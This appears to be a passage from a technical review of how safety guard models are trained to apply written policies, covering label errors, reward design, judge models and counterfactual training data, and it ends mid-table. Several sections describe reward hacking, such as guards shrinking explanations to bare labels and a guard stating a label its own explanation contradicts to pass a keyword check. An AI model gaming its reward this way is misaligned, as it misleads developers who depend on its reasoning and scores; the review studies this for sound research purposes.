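Of the 1,000 invented examples that illustrated this problem for HS-DPO, 5% are mislabelled. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, the expected total size of the advantages for an example is proportional to *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is its match rate. In this set, the hard examples then provide 54% of the training signal, the easy ones 36% and the mislabelled ones 10%, which is about twice their share of the data.

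As the guard learns to classify the easy examples correctly, they contribute less to the training signal, and mislabelled examples can make up a larger share of it. This might be another reason why GRPO helps strong guards less.

The studies provide limited evidence that their labels are correct. Zheng and colleagues used public labels without further human checking. About 35% of GSPR's training examples come from GuardSet-X. Li and colleagues note that the makers of GuardSet-X relied heavily on language models without careful examination or filtering. For ProGuard, Yu and colleagues had three models vote on the category of each harmful item. People agreed with the result in more than 90% of 300 sampled cases, so up to one in ten of these categories may be open to dispute.

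#### How much relabelling changes the score

Errors in test labels can make a guard look worse than it is. Relabelling GuardReasoner's apparent errors raised the 8B guard's F1 from 81.09 to 89.92 on harmful prompts, from 81.22 to 86.98 on harmful responses, and from 89.96 to 96.05 on refusals.

Liu and colleagues had annotators check only the items where the guard disagreed with the label, so the corrections could raise the guard's score but never lower it. Suppose 80 of 1,000 test labels are wrong. The guard disagrees with the labels on 150 items and is right on 60 of them. On another 20 items, the guard and the label are both wrong. The guard's measured accuracy is 85%, and its true accuracy is 89%. Correcting only the 60 labels raises its measured accuracy to 91%, because nobody checks the 20 shared mistakes and they still count as correct.

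The guard's explanations may also have persuaded the annotators in borderline cases, and no comparison group labelled the same texts without them.

Other guards gained much less from the corrected labels:

| Guard | Original F1 on harmful prompts | F1 with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.09 | 89.92 |
| GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt | 78.00 | 81.28 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.47 | 69.37 |

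On the OpenAI Moderation set, Llama Guard 3 fell from 79.69 to 77.66, while GuardReasoner rose from 72.00 to 83.36. Some of the original labels are surely wrong, and guards that make the same errors should lose points when annotators correct the labels. But GuardReasoner's gain is a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong. In a fairer check, annotators would review a random sample that includes items on which the guard and the label agree, without seeing the guard's answer.

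#### Labels that do not change with the policy

If a developer changes the policy in a training prompt but keeps the old label, the reward can train the guard to ignore the change.

When training ProGuard, Yu and colleagues randomly remove categories from the list in the prompt. If the category that covers a harmful text is missing, the correct verdict is still "unsafe", and the guard must suggest a name for the missing category. This makes sense for a guard meant to find new kinds of harm. But it teaches the wrong behavior for a developer who left a category out because the application permits that content, since the guard is rewarded for flagging something the list does not forbid.

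## Rewards that score more than the label

A reward based only on the label gives every correct label the same score, regardless of how the guard reached it. Suppose a bank's AI agent works under a policy of ten rules. Rule 3 forbids sending account statements to outside addresses, and rule 7 forbids deleting records without the customer's consent. The agent breaks both rules. A guard that outputs "unsafe" gets the full reward even if it identified only the rule 3 violation, cited an unrelated rule or guessed.

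Such errors are common. AdaptiveSafety has 500 test items that violate their policy. Feng and colleagues' reported scores imply that GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, flagged 469 of them but listed the wrong rules for 234 of those. Their own guard, AdaGuard-8B, flagged 411 and listed the wrong rules for 124. A reward that checks only the label would give all of these answers full marks.

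### Scoring the list of broken rules

SafePO, the reinforcement learning method behind AdaGuard, scores the whole list. The guard writes an analysis, then the identifiers of all the broken rules in the order of the policy, or "NR" if there are none. The reward depends on how close the list is to the correct one:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1 |
| Right rules, wrong order | 0.8 + 0.15 × F_seq |
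| Any other valid list | −0.5 + F_set + 0.25 × F_seq |
| Invalid | −1 |

- **F_set** measures the overlap between the two lists. It is twice the number of rules they share, divided by the sum of their lengths.
- **F_seq** replaces the number of shared rules with the length of the longest sequence of rules that appears in the same order in both lists.

An answer is invalid if it has no analysis, repeats an identifier or names a rule that isn't in the policy. For the bank's agent, which broke rules 3 and 7, the rewards are:

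| Guard's answer | F_set | F_seq | SafePO reward | Label-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7, 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 3, 7, 9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

A guard that cites only the wrong rule is penalized as much as one that misses the violation altogether. Lucky guesses are also much rarer, since ten rules allow 1,024 different lists of violated rules. And because the numbering changes between AdaGuard's training policies, the guard can't learn that "3" always means a privacy violation and has to look up the rule instead.

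Partial credit also gives the guard more to learn from under GRPO, which compares each rollout's reward with the group average. If four rollouts answer "3, 7", "3, 7, 9", "3" and "9", a label-only reward gives them all 1, so the guard learns nothing. Under SafePO their average reward is 0.33, so training makes the exact answer more likely and "9" less likely.

Other teams reward the choice of rule more simply. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, rewards the guard for giving the correct safe or unsafe label and for naming the correct category or rule. *RePolicy* (2026) trains a guard for AI agents that first retrieves policies from a small library, and bases part of the reward on whether the right policy is among them.

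### Dividing the weight between analysis and verdict

SafePO gives one third of the total training weight to the analysis tokens and two thirds to the verdict tokens, including the tags around the verdict. If an answer has 200 analysis tokens and 10 verdict tokens, each verdict token counts 40 times as much as each analysis token. With equal weights per token, the verdict would get less than 5% of the total.

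Within each part, a second network called the value model shifts some weight between tokens. It predicts the final reward from the answer so far. Tokens get more weight where the prediction drops sharply in a bad answer or rises sharply in a good one. The two parts' total weights stay fixed at one third and two thirds. The value model has no influence until it predicts rewards better than the average of the other rollouts' scores does.

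Feng and colleagues acknowledge that none of this checks the analysis itself, so SafePO can also reinforce false statements that come before a correct list.

### AdaGuard before and after reinforcement learning

The table compares each supervised checkpoint with the one after SafePO, in percent:

| Guard | Test set | Accuracy | Exact rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | DynaBench | 74.77 → 76.80 | 67.40 → 70.72 |
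| 8B | AdaptiveSafety | 88.40 → 89.50 | 76.20 → 77.10 |
| 4B | DynaBench | 72.56 → 71.82 | 63.35 → 63.72 |
| 4B | AdaptiveSafety | 89.90 → 89.30 | 77.20 → 76.60 |
| 0.6B | DynaBench | 51.01 → 51.38 | 43.83 → 44.94 |
| 0.6B | AdaptiveSafety | 81.70 → 82.60 | 66.70 → 68.10 |

The 8B guard improved on every measure, while the 4B guard got slightly worse on three of the four. On DynaBench, the 8B guard judged 11 more of the 543 conversations correctly and gave 18 more exact lists. These gains are small compared with the gain from supervised fine-tuning, which had already raised the 8B guard's accuracy on DynaBench by 23 points.

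At all three sizes, the exact-list score on DynaBench changed more favourably than accuracy did. One would expect this from a reward for the full list, but the evidence is weak. Each score comes from a single run, and the supervised scores come from an older evaluation program that calculated the space for the input differently. Feng and colleagues therefore call the comparison descriptive. They also have no ablations that remove the partial credit, the fixed weights or the value model, so a plain label reward might have done as well.

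### When the explanation disappears

Reward hacking is when a model raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a mild form of it in models trained to apply written policies to content and accounts on Meta's platforms. When rewarded for the final label, the models shortened their explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until little remained but "True" or "False". Performance also soon stopped improving. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports a similar collapse on ArMeme, a dataset of memes.

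It's debatable whether this deserves the name, because the reward scored only the label, and a guard that gets the label right in fewer words is cheaper to run. Shorter reasoning is a problem, though, if the developer has to justify the guard's decisions or if longer reasoning would have improved the hard ones.

The collapse can also make a guard look more truthful than it is. During training at Meta, measured factual errors fell largely because shorter explanations contained fewer claims to check. When the team did supervised fine-tuning first, the guard kept its structured explanations, but more of them contained claims that the policy or content didn't support.

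*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang et al., 2026) reports a more obvious reward hack. The reward checked for keywords, including the label. In one example, the guard called a request "harmless", then explained that the user wanted British venues that skip age checks for alcohol and that helping would be harmful. This response passed the keyword check, which did not test for contradictions.

The researchers replaced the keyword reward with a language model as judge. An answer earns 1 only if it contains exactly one valid label, the label is correct, and the explanation agrees with both the label and a reference explanation. Otherwise it earns 0. In the first six training steps, the keyword reward rose almost to 1 while the judge's reward stayed lower. The researchers say this validates the judge, but a stricter test usually produces lower scores. They don't compare the accuracy of guards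 trained with each reward.

### Meta's rubric reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues combined four scores with equal weights:

R = ¼ (R_label + R_format + R_length + R_rubric)

R_label checks the verdict, R_format checks the layout, and R_length rewards explanations whose length falls within a target range. R_rubric scores the reasoning against a list of questions for the task, such as whether it correctly compares two profile pictures. The answers to these questions come from either a judge or human annotations.

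They tested the additions on one task with two models. These are F1 scores with confidence intervals:

| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| + length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| + rubric | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The full reward did best on both models, with higher precision and recall than the baseline, but the intervals overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The rubric score also kept rising long after the label score had levelled off. This could mean that the guard was still learning to apply the policy, or that it was learning to produce outputs that the judge scores highly.

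Weighting the scores equally can reward a wrong verdict more than a right one. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a wrong verdict with a tidy explanation that satisfies the judge earns 0.75, while a right verdict in the right format earns only 0.5 if its explanation is too short and fails the rubric. Training would then favour the wrong verdict. A good judge should catch many of these cases, but the formula doesn't rule them out.

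#### How the results scale

Other training settings mattered at least as much as the reward. On the same task, recall at 90% precision was 0.18 with an effective batch size of 128, 0.81 with 1,024 and 0.85 with 2,048, and did not improve at 4,096. Performance rose from 0.17 with 8 rollouts per text to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On a second task, it rose only from 0.53 with 8 rollouts to 0.64 with 128. The paper doesn't specify whether the batch size stayed fixed when the number of rollouts changed, so the two trends may partly reflect the same effect.

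Much of the improvement seems to come from giving right answers more consistently. On the second task, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised the chance of a right answer on a single attempt from 0.72 to 0.82. Requiring at least half of 32 attempts to be right, instead of scoring a single attempt, raised the supervised model's score from 0.72 to 0.77, but the final model's only from 0.82 to 0.83.

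The paper claims that reinforcement learning needs 10 to 100 times less data than supervised fine-tuning. Models trained with reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched supervised models trained on tens of thousands. But the team chose high-quality examples for reinforcement learning, sampled in the same way as its ground-truth standard, so better labels may explain part of the advantage.

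The 100-fold figure depends on selecting examples by disagreement. The team sampled six answers to each of 677 examples and kept the 61 on which the answers differed. Training on these gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set and 0.79 for examples the model always got right. This is good evidence for training on examples that the model gets right only some of the time, at least on this task. However, the best F1 in the rubric results was only 0.61 for the same task and model. The paper does not explain the difference, and the rubric might help less under the settings that reached 0.88.

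### A critique for advertising rules

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BLM-Guard*, trained a guard for short video advertisements at the Chinese company Kuaishou. Its reward is the sum of three scores:

- **Rule score:** 1 if the guard names both the right scenario, such as misleading marketing, and the right violation, such as an exaggerated income claim. Naming only the scenario earns 0.5.
- **Format score:** 1 if the answer has separate, tagged sections for the reasoning and the verdict.
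- **Critique score:** a weighted score from a judge, which the researchers call a guide model.

The guide model receives the guard's reasoning, the correct labels and the moderation guidelines. It writes weighted scoring principles for the case, such as clear causal reasoning, and scores the guard's answer on them. For example, if an advertisement promises $5,000 a week for work on a phone, a guard that picks the right labels but discusses only the actor's clothes would get the full rule score and lose points on the guide model's critique.

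The ablation shows a large gain from the critique. Strict accuracy requires both the scenario and the violation to be right:

| Training | Strict accuracy | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with rules | 0.783 | 0.867 | 0.776 |
| + rule-based reinforcement learning | 0.801 | 0.894 | 0.781 |
| + critique | 0.914 | 0.969 | 0.845 |

Eleven points of strict accuracy is a surprisingly large effect for a score that mainly concerns reasoning. The guide model is given the correct labels and gives top marks only when the conclusion is also right, so the critique may partly work by putting extra weight on the labels. The critique can also separate rollouts that would otherwise tie. This would matter here because the team selected examples that the guard had failed in all four attempts, and a right-or-wrong reward provides no learning signal when every attempt fails. An experiment that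 doubled the rule score would help distinguish these explanations.

The consistency score is weaker evidence because a guide model based on GPT-4o produced it. If a similar model supplied the training reward, the guard may partly have learned to produce what such a model scores highly. Yang and colleagues also present the critique as a way to handle changing policies, but the ablation doesn't change the policy between training and testing.

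### Multiplying instead of adding

Capital One's AdaGuard, which is unrelated to SafePO, uses a judge in a way that avoids the problem with Meta's sum. Kazemi Rad and colleagues start with a score for the verdict on each policy. When the guard writes a rationale, they also sample its verdict without one. The base score is:

| Verdict with a rationale | Verdict without one | Base score |
|---|---|---|
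| Right | Wrong | 1.5 |
| Right | Right | 1.0, or 0.8 if the case is easy |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

A judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then rates the rationale from 1 to 5. If the rationale corrected the verdict, a rating of 5 multiplies the score by 1.5 and a rating of 1 halves it, so the result is between 0.75 and 2.25. If the verdict is wrong, a poor rationale increases the penalty by up to half, but a good one never reduces it. An unnecessary rationale earns no bonus even if it is well written, because the guard could otherwise raise its score by writing one for every easy case.

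The researchers tested this reward on held-out policy categories, so their result is more relevant to custom policies than BLM-Guard's. Reinforcement learning raised F1 from 76.5 to 80.1 for the Gemma-based guard and from 46.3 to 64.5 for the Nemotron-based one. Both guards also began writing a rationale for about a third of policies, so the reward for reasoning may have contributed as much to the gains as the judge did.

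The ablation on Gemma suggests that the judge contributed little to accuracy on its own. F1 was 78.1 with the comparison between the two verdicts but no judge, and 80.0 with both. But guards trained with neither feature, or with the judge alone, also reached about 80 by writing a rationale for nearly every policy. The judge seems to have helped the guard reason less without losing accuracy, rather than improving its verdicts.

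### New errors from the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, B is bias and ε is random noise. The bias might favour long answers, flattery or statements that the answer is good. Reward hacking occurs when training raises B instead of r_true.

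GRPO can amplify a slight bias in the judge's scores. If the judge adds the same amount to every rollout in a group, the bias cancels when GRPO subtracts the average. But suppose four rollouts have the right verdict and equally good reasoning, and the judge gives one of them 0.02 extra because it is longer. In versions of GRPO that divide by the group's standard deviation, including Meta's, the long rollout gets an advantage of about 1.7, the same as the only right verdict in a group of four would get under a label-only reward. As the guard improves and its verdicts agree more often, small differences in the judge's scores account for more of the training signal.

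Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b's ratings with those of one human annotator on 82 rationales. The two agreed 85% to 93% of the time on whether a rationale passed, depending on the criterion. This is encouraging, but another model wrote those rationales for the training data, and agreement could be lower on text from a guard trained over thousands of rollouts to earn high ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the judge has style and content biases.

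Judges also make training require more computation. Each update of Capital One's guard uses 64 inputs with 16 rollouts each and about six policies per input, or roughly 6,000 verdicts, and the judge has to rate every rationale among them. At Meta, the judge's capacity limited how many rollouts the team could use. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that GRPO clearly improved verdicts given after an explanation, even without relying on a judge. However, its developers released a model with supervised training only, to keep it simple and fast.

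### Whether any reward checks that the rationale is true

A reward based only on labels would give a guard full reward for correct labels even if it explained them badly. *TRACE* (2026) describes a case in which a guard called Octopus correctly labelled a prompt, a model's reasoning and the model's response as unsafe, but its explanations did not identify the unsafe passages.

*ExPO-HM* (2025), which concerns hateful memes, tries to score explanations without a judge. It rewards those that lead to a confident and correct decision, and measures confidence by the entropy of the decision *d* given the explanation *e* and the input *x*:

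H(*d* | *e*, *x*) = −Σ P(*d* | *e*, *x*) log P(*d* | *e*, *x*)

If an explanation leaves the model 60% sure that a meme is hateful, the entropy is 0.67, compared with 0.06 at 99%. The entropy penalty therefore discourages vague explanations but not false ones. In the hunting example, "Weapons are dangerous" could lead to a confident and correct "unsafe" label, even though the policy permits questions about weapons.

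Judges come closer, but they check different things. Wang and colleagues score policy grounding, but only to filter training data. Huang and colleagues' judge mostly checks that the explanation fits the label and agrees with a reference explanation. DeepSeek-R1 wrote those references after receiving the labels, so a guard can be rewarded for repeating R1's mistakes. Meta's rubric includes questions about the policy and the evidence, but when a judge answers them, the reward still depends on another model's judgment.

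The most direct check uses human annotations as the rubric answers, as in one of Meta's tasks. For example, if people have recorded whether a post contains a link, a program can compare the guard's answer with theirs. Adding this kind of reward raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 4% over label and format rewards alone. The reward can check only annotated facts, so a developer would need new annotations for a custom policy that depends on other facts.

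## Training data that ties the verdict to the written policy

Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning all train the guard to match the answers in its training data. If those answers don't depend on the policy, no loss or reward will teach the guard to use the policy.

### How a guard learns to ignore the policy

If every policy in the training data forbids help with weapons, the guard model can learn to flag questions about ammunition for deer hunting without using the policy. It will then probably keep flagging them when a hunting outfitter's policy permits them.

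What matters is how well the text predicts the verdict without the policy. If a share *q* of the training examples with a certain kind of text are violations, a guard that ignores the policy can't get its average loss on their verdicts below:

H(*q*) = −*q* log *q* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*)

A guard that applies the policy correctly can bring this loss close to 0, so reading the policy can reduce the loss by at most H(*q*). This maximum reduction is 0 if such texts are always violations, 0.33 if they are violations 90% of the time, and 0.69 if they are violations half of the time. Training therefore pushes the guard hardest to read the policy when the same text appears with policies that require opposite verdicts.

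### Removing a rule and shuffling the list

*LPG* tests for the shortcut in two ways. The first takes a text that breaks the policy and deletes from the policy only the rules that the text breaks. If a customer asks the outfitter's chatbot for help with hunting out of season, the test deletes the rule against this and keeps the rest. The correct verdict then changes from "unsafe" to "safe", and the flip rate measures how often the model's verdict changes with it.

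The other test reorders the rules without changing their content, so the verdict should stay the same. It uses 2,000 examples from GuardSet-X, and the consistency rate is the share of them on which a model's verdict doesn't change.

| Model | Flip rate | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.60 | 72.83 | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 82% | 77.25 | 77.68 | 89.1% |
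| GuardReasoner-3B | – | 60.70 | 67.07 | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.65 | 74.23 | 86.7% |

Qwen3-4B is a general model with no special guard training, yet its flip rate is much higher than DynaGuard-8B's. DynaGuard also lost the most accuracy when the rules were shuffled.

DynaGuard's verdicts do depend partly on the policy. When the researchers removed every rule, all three models in the removal test called almost everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. A pure harm detector would have kept flagging harmful text. DynaGuard seems to need some policy before it flags a conversation, but often doesn't check whether the policy still contains the rule that the conversation broke.

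The flip rates are less precise than they look. Qwen3-4B's accuracy and F1 imply that it caught only about 37 violations with the full policy, so a flip rate of 64% makes sense only as a share of the violations it caught, although the paper doesn't state this. DynaGuard caught about 100, so the two rates cover different conversations, and Qwen3-4B may have caught mainly the obvious cases. Still, the 28-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

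Some conversations might also break a second rule that the labels missed, in which case "unsafe" would still be correct after the removal. This is probably rare. Feng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on DynaBench, which seems to be the source of these conversations. The model gave the right verdict 451 times, and in 450 of those cases its list of broken rules matched the labels exactly.

The shuffling results are more mixed. DynaGuard gave the same verdict in every order more often than Qwen3-4B without thinking, and was still slightly more accurate than Qwen3-4B after shuffling. GuardReasoner-3B's accuracy rose 6 points with shuffling, which suggests that something about the original order was unusual. Each example counts as either consistent or inconsistent, so a consistency rate of 79.6% always has a standard deviation of about 40 points. The high standard deviations that the paper cites as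 further evidence of arbitrary verdicts therefore add no information to the rates themselves.

#### Did specialised training make DynaGuard worse?

The LPG team concludes that fine-tuning on policies weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about them. The experiment can't establish this, because the team compared DynaGuard-8B with Qwen3-4B, and DynaGuard-8B was fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B. Testing Qwen3-8B, or the 4B version of DynaGuard, would have given a direct before-and-after comparison.

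The team also proposes a rival guard model and doesn't report its results on either test. This is no reason to dismiss the findings, but it would be valuable for researchers without a competing model to repeat the tests.

Specialised training made Qwen3-8B better at finding violations of unfamiliar rules. In tests by Hoover and colleagues, its F1 on DynaBench rose from 60.7 before fine-tuning to 73.1 afterwards, on rules that did not appear in training. The training may also have made the model worse at noticing when a rule is missing, which most benchmarks wouldn't reveal.

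### Forty thousand synthetic policies

DynaGuard, which Hoover and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, gets most of its variety from synthetic policies. The team built its training data, also called DynaBench, in four steps:

1. People wrote about 500 rules on subjects such as refunds, tone, privacy law and the use of tools. Three language models helped expand these to 5,000, and people removed the unclear ones.
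2. The team combined rules into policies, usually with only a few rules each but sometimes with dozens. A language model paraphrased them, which produced 40,000 different policies.
3. Smaller language models wrote conversations between a user and a business's chatbot for each policy. In some, the user tries to trick the chatbot into breaking a rule.
4. GPT-4o checked each conversation against one rule at a time. The conversation violates the policy if it breaks any of the rules.

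Typical rules are "Do not give discounts" and "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days".

Checking one rule at a time is easier for GPT-4o than judging a whole policy, but errors add up across the rules. If GPT-4o wrongly reported a violation in 1% of its checks, about 10% of compliant conversations with ten-rule policies would get the wrong label. The labels still seem fairly good. Human annotators agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a sample of 743, which the team had weighted towards long policies and conversations.

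The team fine-tuned the guard on 40,000 of these examples and 40,000 from four harm-detection datasets. The harm-detection examples also came with simple policies, such as "Do not print harmful content". A third of the 80,000 examples included rationales. The team then trained the guard with GRPO on another 11,000 examples from the same mixture.

An ablation on Qwen3-4B shows how much the choice of data matters. Every trained version went through supervised fine-tuning and then the same amount of GRPO. The scores are F1:

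| Supervised training data | WildGuard (harm) | DynaBench (custom policies) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| 40,000 harm examples | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| 40,000 DynaBench examples | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| 40,000, half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| 80,000, half of each | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Switching from harm data to DynaBench data raised F1 on custom policies by 42 points when the training method and number of examples stayed the same. This is the clearest evidence that varied policies matter more than the training algorithm. The harm data also included written policies, 60 for WildGuard alone, so adding a policy to the prompt is evidently not enough if its rules only restate familiar harms.

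There is some trade-off between applying custom policies and detecting harm. The last version had as many DynaBench examples as the one trained only on them, but the added harm data lowered its score on custom policies by 3.6 points while raising its harm detection score by 6.5. Continuing GRPO beyond 11,000 examples led to a similar trade-off, improving validation scores on custom policies but lowering them on harm.

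Part of the 42-point gain must come from the similarity between the training and test conversations, which the same team designed. Hoover and colleagues also ran a more independent check with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as formatting requirements. They gave DynaGuard-8B each instruction as a policy and had it judge Ministral-8B's answers. It caught 157 of 232 failures and wrongly flagged 43 of 309 correct answers, an accuracy of 78%. Because the failures were breaches of instructions rather than familiar harms, DynaGuard must have used the policies to find most of them.

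It still has trouble with complicated rules. On DynaBench, it was wrong in 61% of the cases that test rules with several clauses and 53% of those that test counting. Developers often put exceptions in extra clauses, so this is a serious weakness for custom policies.

DynaGuard's training data may also explain its low flip rate. The language models wrote each conversation to fit a particular policy, and the team doesn't describe pairing the same conversation with a policy that lacks the broken rule. In this data, a chatbot giving in to a pushy user is therefore a good sign of a violation. That sign remains when someone deletes the rule, so a guard that relies on it will keep answering "unsafe". This is untested, but it would explain why a guard can apply new rules well and still miss their removal.

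### New lists with the same labels

The LPG team set out to ensure that its guard never sees the same list of rules twice. Its training set has about 40,000 examples, roughly half from DynaBench and GuardSet-X and half from ordinary harm-detection datasets. For the ordinary datasets, the team rewrote each harm category as a one-sentence rule. It then gave each example a new list:

1. Draw between 4 and 10 rules from the dataset's own set.
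2. If the text is unsafe, make sure that the list includes every rule it breaks.
3. In 30% of cases, add one or two rules from another dataset.
4. Shuffle the list.

A dataset with 14 rules allows more than 17 million ordered lists of seven. Like AdaGuard, LPG must also identify the broken rules by number.

However, the second step still allows the shortcut. A harmful text from these datasets always appears with a rule that forbids it, so its label is always "unsafe". The guard can classify the text by general harmfulness and use the list only to find the number of the broken rule. The obvious remedy is to leave the broken rule out of some lists and change the label to "safe". The LPG team did this for its test data, but its description of the training data includes no such examples.

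For that test, the team shuffled the rules in half of DynaBench's examples. In 30% of the unsafe examples, it removed the violated rules and changed the label. These changes lowered DynaGuard-4B's accuracy from 71.8% to 59.5%, but LPG's only from 73.9% to 72.2%. LPG's small drop is uncertain because its accuracy and F1 on the original DynaBench test can't both be right if that test has the 543 items and 267 violations that Feng and colleagues report.

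LPG also reasons in internal states instead of words, which could explain part of its advantage. To separate this effect from that of the data, the team trained a version that goes straight to the verdict. It scored 68.1% on the modified test, still almost 9 points above DynaGuard-4B, which is the same size. The training data and the requirement to name the broken rules together seem to account for most of LPG's lead. Some of this lead arises because LPG was trained on shuffled lists like those in the test and DynaGuard was not.

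#### Several taxonomies at once

GSPR gets its variety from existing lists of harm categories. Li and colleagues combined 19 taxonomies with 167 categories in total, 91 of which come from human resources and education policies. Each prompt contains a sample of categories from one taxonomy, including the correct one if the text is harmful. Some prompts also have an "others" category.

The best test of this variety is a comparison with RSafe, which uses the same 18 categories in every prompt. Li and colleagues retrained RSafe on GSPR's data, then repeated the training with GSPR's varied prompts and the same rewards, which scored only the format and the safe or unsafe verdict. The table shows accuracy averaged over four test sets with familiar taxonomies and four with new ones:

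| Base model | Categories in training prompts | Verdict, familiar | Verdict, new | Category, familiar | Category, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | 78.3 | 86.9 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 84.2 | 91.6 | 30.2 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Varied | 85.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 83.9 | 92.7 | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed | 84.0 | 91.8 | 21.7 | 18.5 |
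| Qwen3-8B | Varied | 84.4 | 93.0 | 66.0 | 72.2 |

Varied prompts improved the verdict by only 0.4 to 1.3 points. This is unsurprising because the labels mark harmful texts as unsafe whichever categories the prompt lists, so the guard can usually reach the right verdict without using the list.

The effect on naming the category was much larger. Before training, Qwen3 chose the right category from a new taxonomy 76.5% of the time. Training with a fixed list reduced this to 18.5%, while varied lists kept it at 72.2%. Because the model's verdicts hardly changed, a developer who looked only at verdict accuracy would have missed the drop. The lists may not be the only cause, because GSPR's prompt also asks for a category and RSafe's does not. The guard trained with the fixed list may have become worse at naming categories because its training prompt didn't ask for one.

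### Conversations with their own permitted topics

Sreedhar and colleagues added a topic-following dataset in which harm is largely irrelevant. It has 1,080 conversations in nine domains, each with instructions about what the chatbot may discuss. The guard must decide whether each user message stays within the allowed topics.

For example, a bank might restrict its chatbot to mortgages. A request for a pasta recipe is then labeled a violation, although the same request would be fine on a cooking site.

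DeepSeek-R1 wrote rationales for these conversations, and the team trained guards on them together with the usual safety data. These are the F1 scores on CoSApien, the test whose policies can permit what a guard normally flags:

| Base model and safety data | Rationale | Without topic data | With topic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, WildGuardMix | Full | 0.862 | 0.909 |
| Llama 8B, WildGuardMix | One sentence | 0.837 | 0.867 |
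| Llama 8B, Aegis 2.0 | Full | 0.848 | 0.861 |
| Gemma-3-4B, WildGuardMix | Full | 0.837 | 0.851 |

All four scores rose, but the gain of 0.047 in the first row probably overstates the improvement. Its baseline is a guard trained on 5,000 safety examples. The guard trained on all of WildGuardMix scored 0.882 without topic data, and the gain over that guard is 0.027. The gains for Aegis 2.0 and Gemma are smaller than the usual variation of about 0.02 between repeated answers, so they are weak evidence on their own.

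The results for single policies are erratic. On the game developer's policy, topic data raised the first guard's F1 from 0.813 to 0.929, but lowered the one-sentence guard's from 0.765 to 0.722 and barely changed Gemma's. With 40 prompts per policy, these differences could easily be noise.

The overall result is still encouraging for such a small dataset. The team didn't try adding the same number of ordinary safety examples, but that probably would have helped less, since going from 5,000 WildGuardMix examples to about 87,000 raised the CoSApien score by only 0.020. Adding topic data seems to have little effect on harm detection, where Gemma averaged 0.828 with it and 0.830 without it.

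### Changing one thing at a time

Feng and colleagues attack the shortcut most directly. Besides AdaptiveSafety's policy counterfactuals, which change the rules but keep the record of what the agent did, they made two other kinds of altered example:

- **Behavioural counterfactuals** keep the policy and change what happened, such as whether the agent had authorisation, whether it refused or whether a tool call succeeded.
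- **Structural changes** reorder or renumber the rules, or add related rules that the agent didn't break.

An invented case shows how all three kinds work. A user asks a law firm's AI agent to email a contract to an outside consultant. The agent sends it, and the email arrives. Rule 1 of the firm's policy forbids deleting files, and rule 2 forbids sending contracts outside the firm.

| Version | Change | Correct verdict |
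|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Rule 2 |
| Policy counterfactual | Rule 2 now makes an exception for consultants | No violation |
| Behavioural counterfactual | The agent declines to send the contract | No violation |
| Reordered rules | The two rules swap places and numbers | Rule 1 |

The policy counterfactual keeps the original record but changes the policy so that the verdict is reversed. A guard that ignores the policy can't tell the two examples apart, so it can do no better than *q* = 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.69 per verdict.

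The behavioural counterfactual prevents a different mistake, in which the guard reads the policy but uses it only to match topics. For example, if the policy has a rule about emailing contracts and the user asks the agent to email one, the guard might answer "rule 2" without checking what the agent did.

After making these changes, the team had each policy and record judged again, so that the stored verdict changes when it should. It kept related versions together in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise a guard could be tested on a near-copy of a record it had memorised in training.

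The paper doesn't report how many of the 10,939 training examples come from each kind of change. The design is convincing, but the paper also doesn't report results for a guard trained without the counterfactuals, so how much they contribute to the scores is unknown.

### How much of AdaGuard's gain carries over

AdaGuard-4B started from Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. Supervised fine-tuning on AdaptiveSafety raised its accuracy on the AdaptiveSafety test set from 59.00% to 89.90%, before any reinforcement learning with SafePO. This gain of about 31 points can't be attributed entirely to the counterfactuals, because two other things also changed.

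One is the output format, which fine-tuning would have changed even without counterfactuals.

The other is the resemblance between training and test. Both sets come from the same pipeline, with similar agent records, rules and ways of altering them. DynaBench provides a check, because AdaGuard didn't train on it. These are accuracies in Feng and colleagues' tests:

| Guard | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
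|---|---|---|
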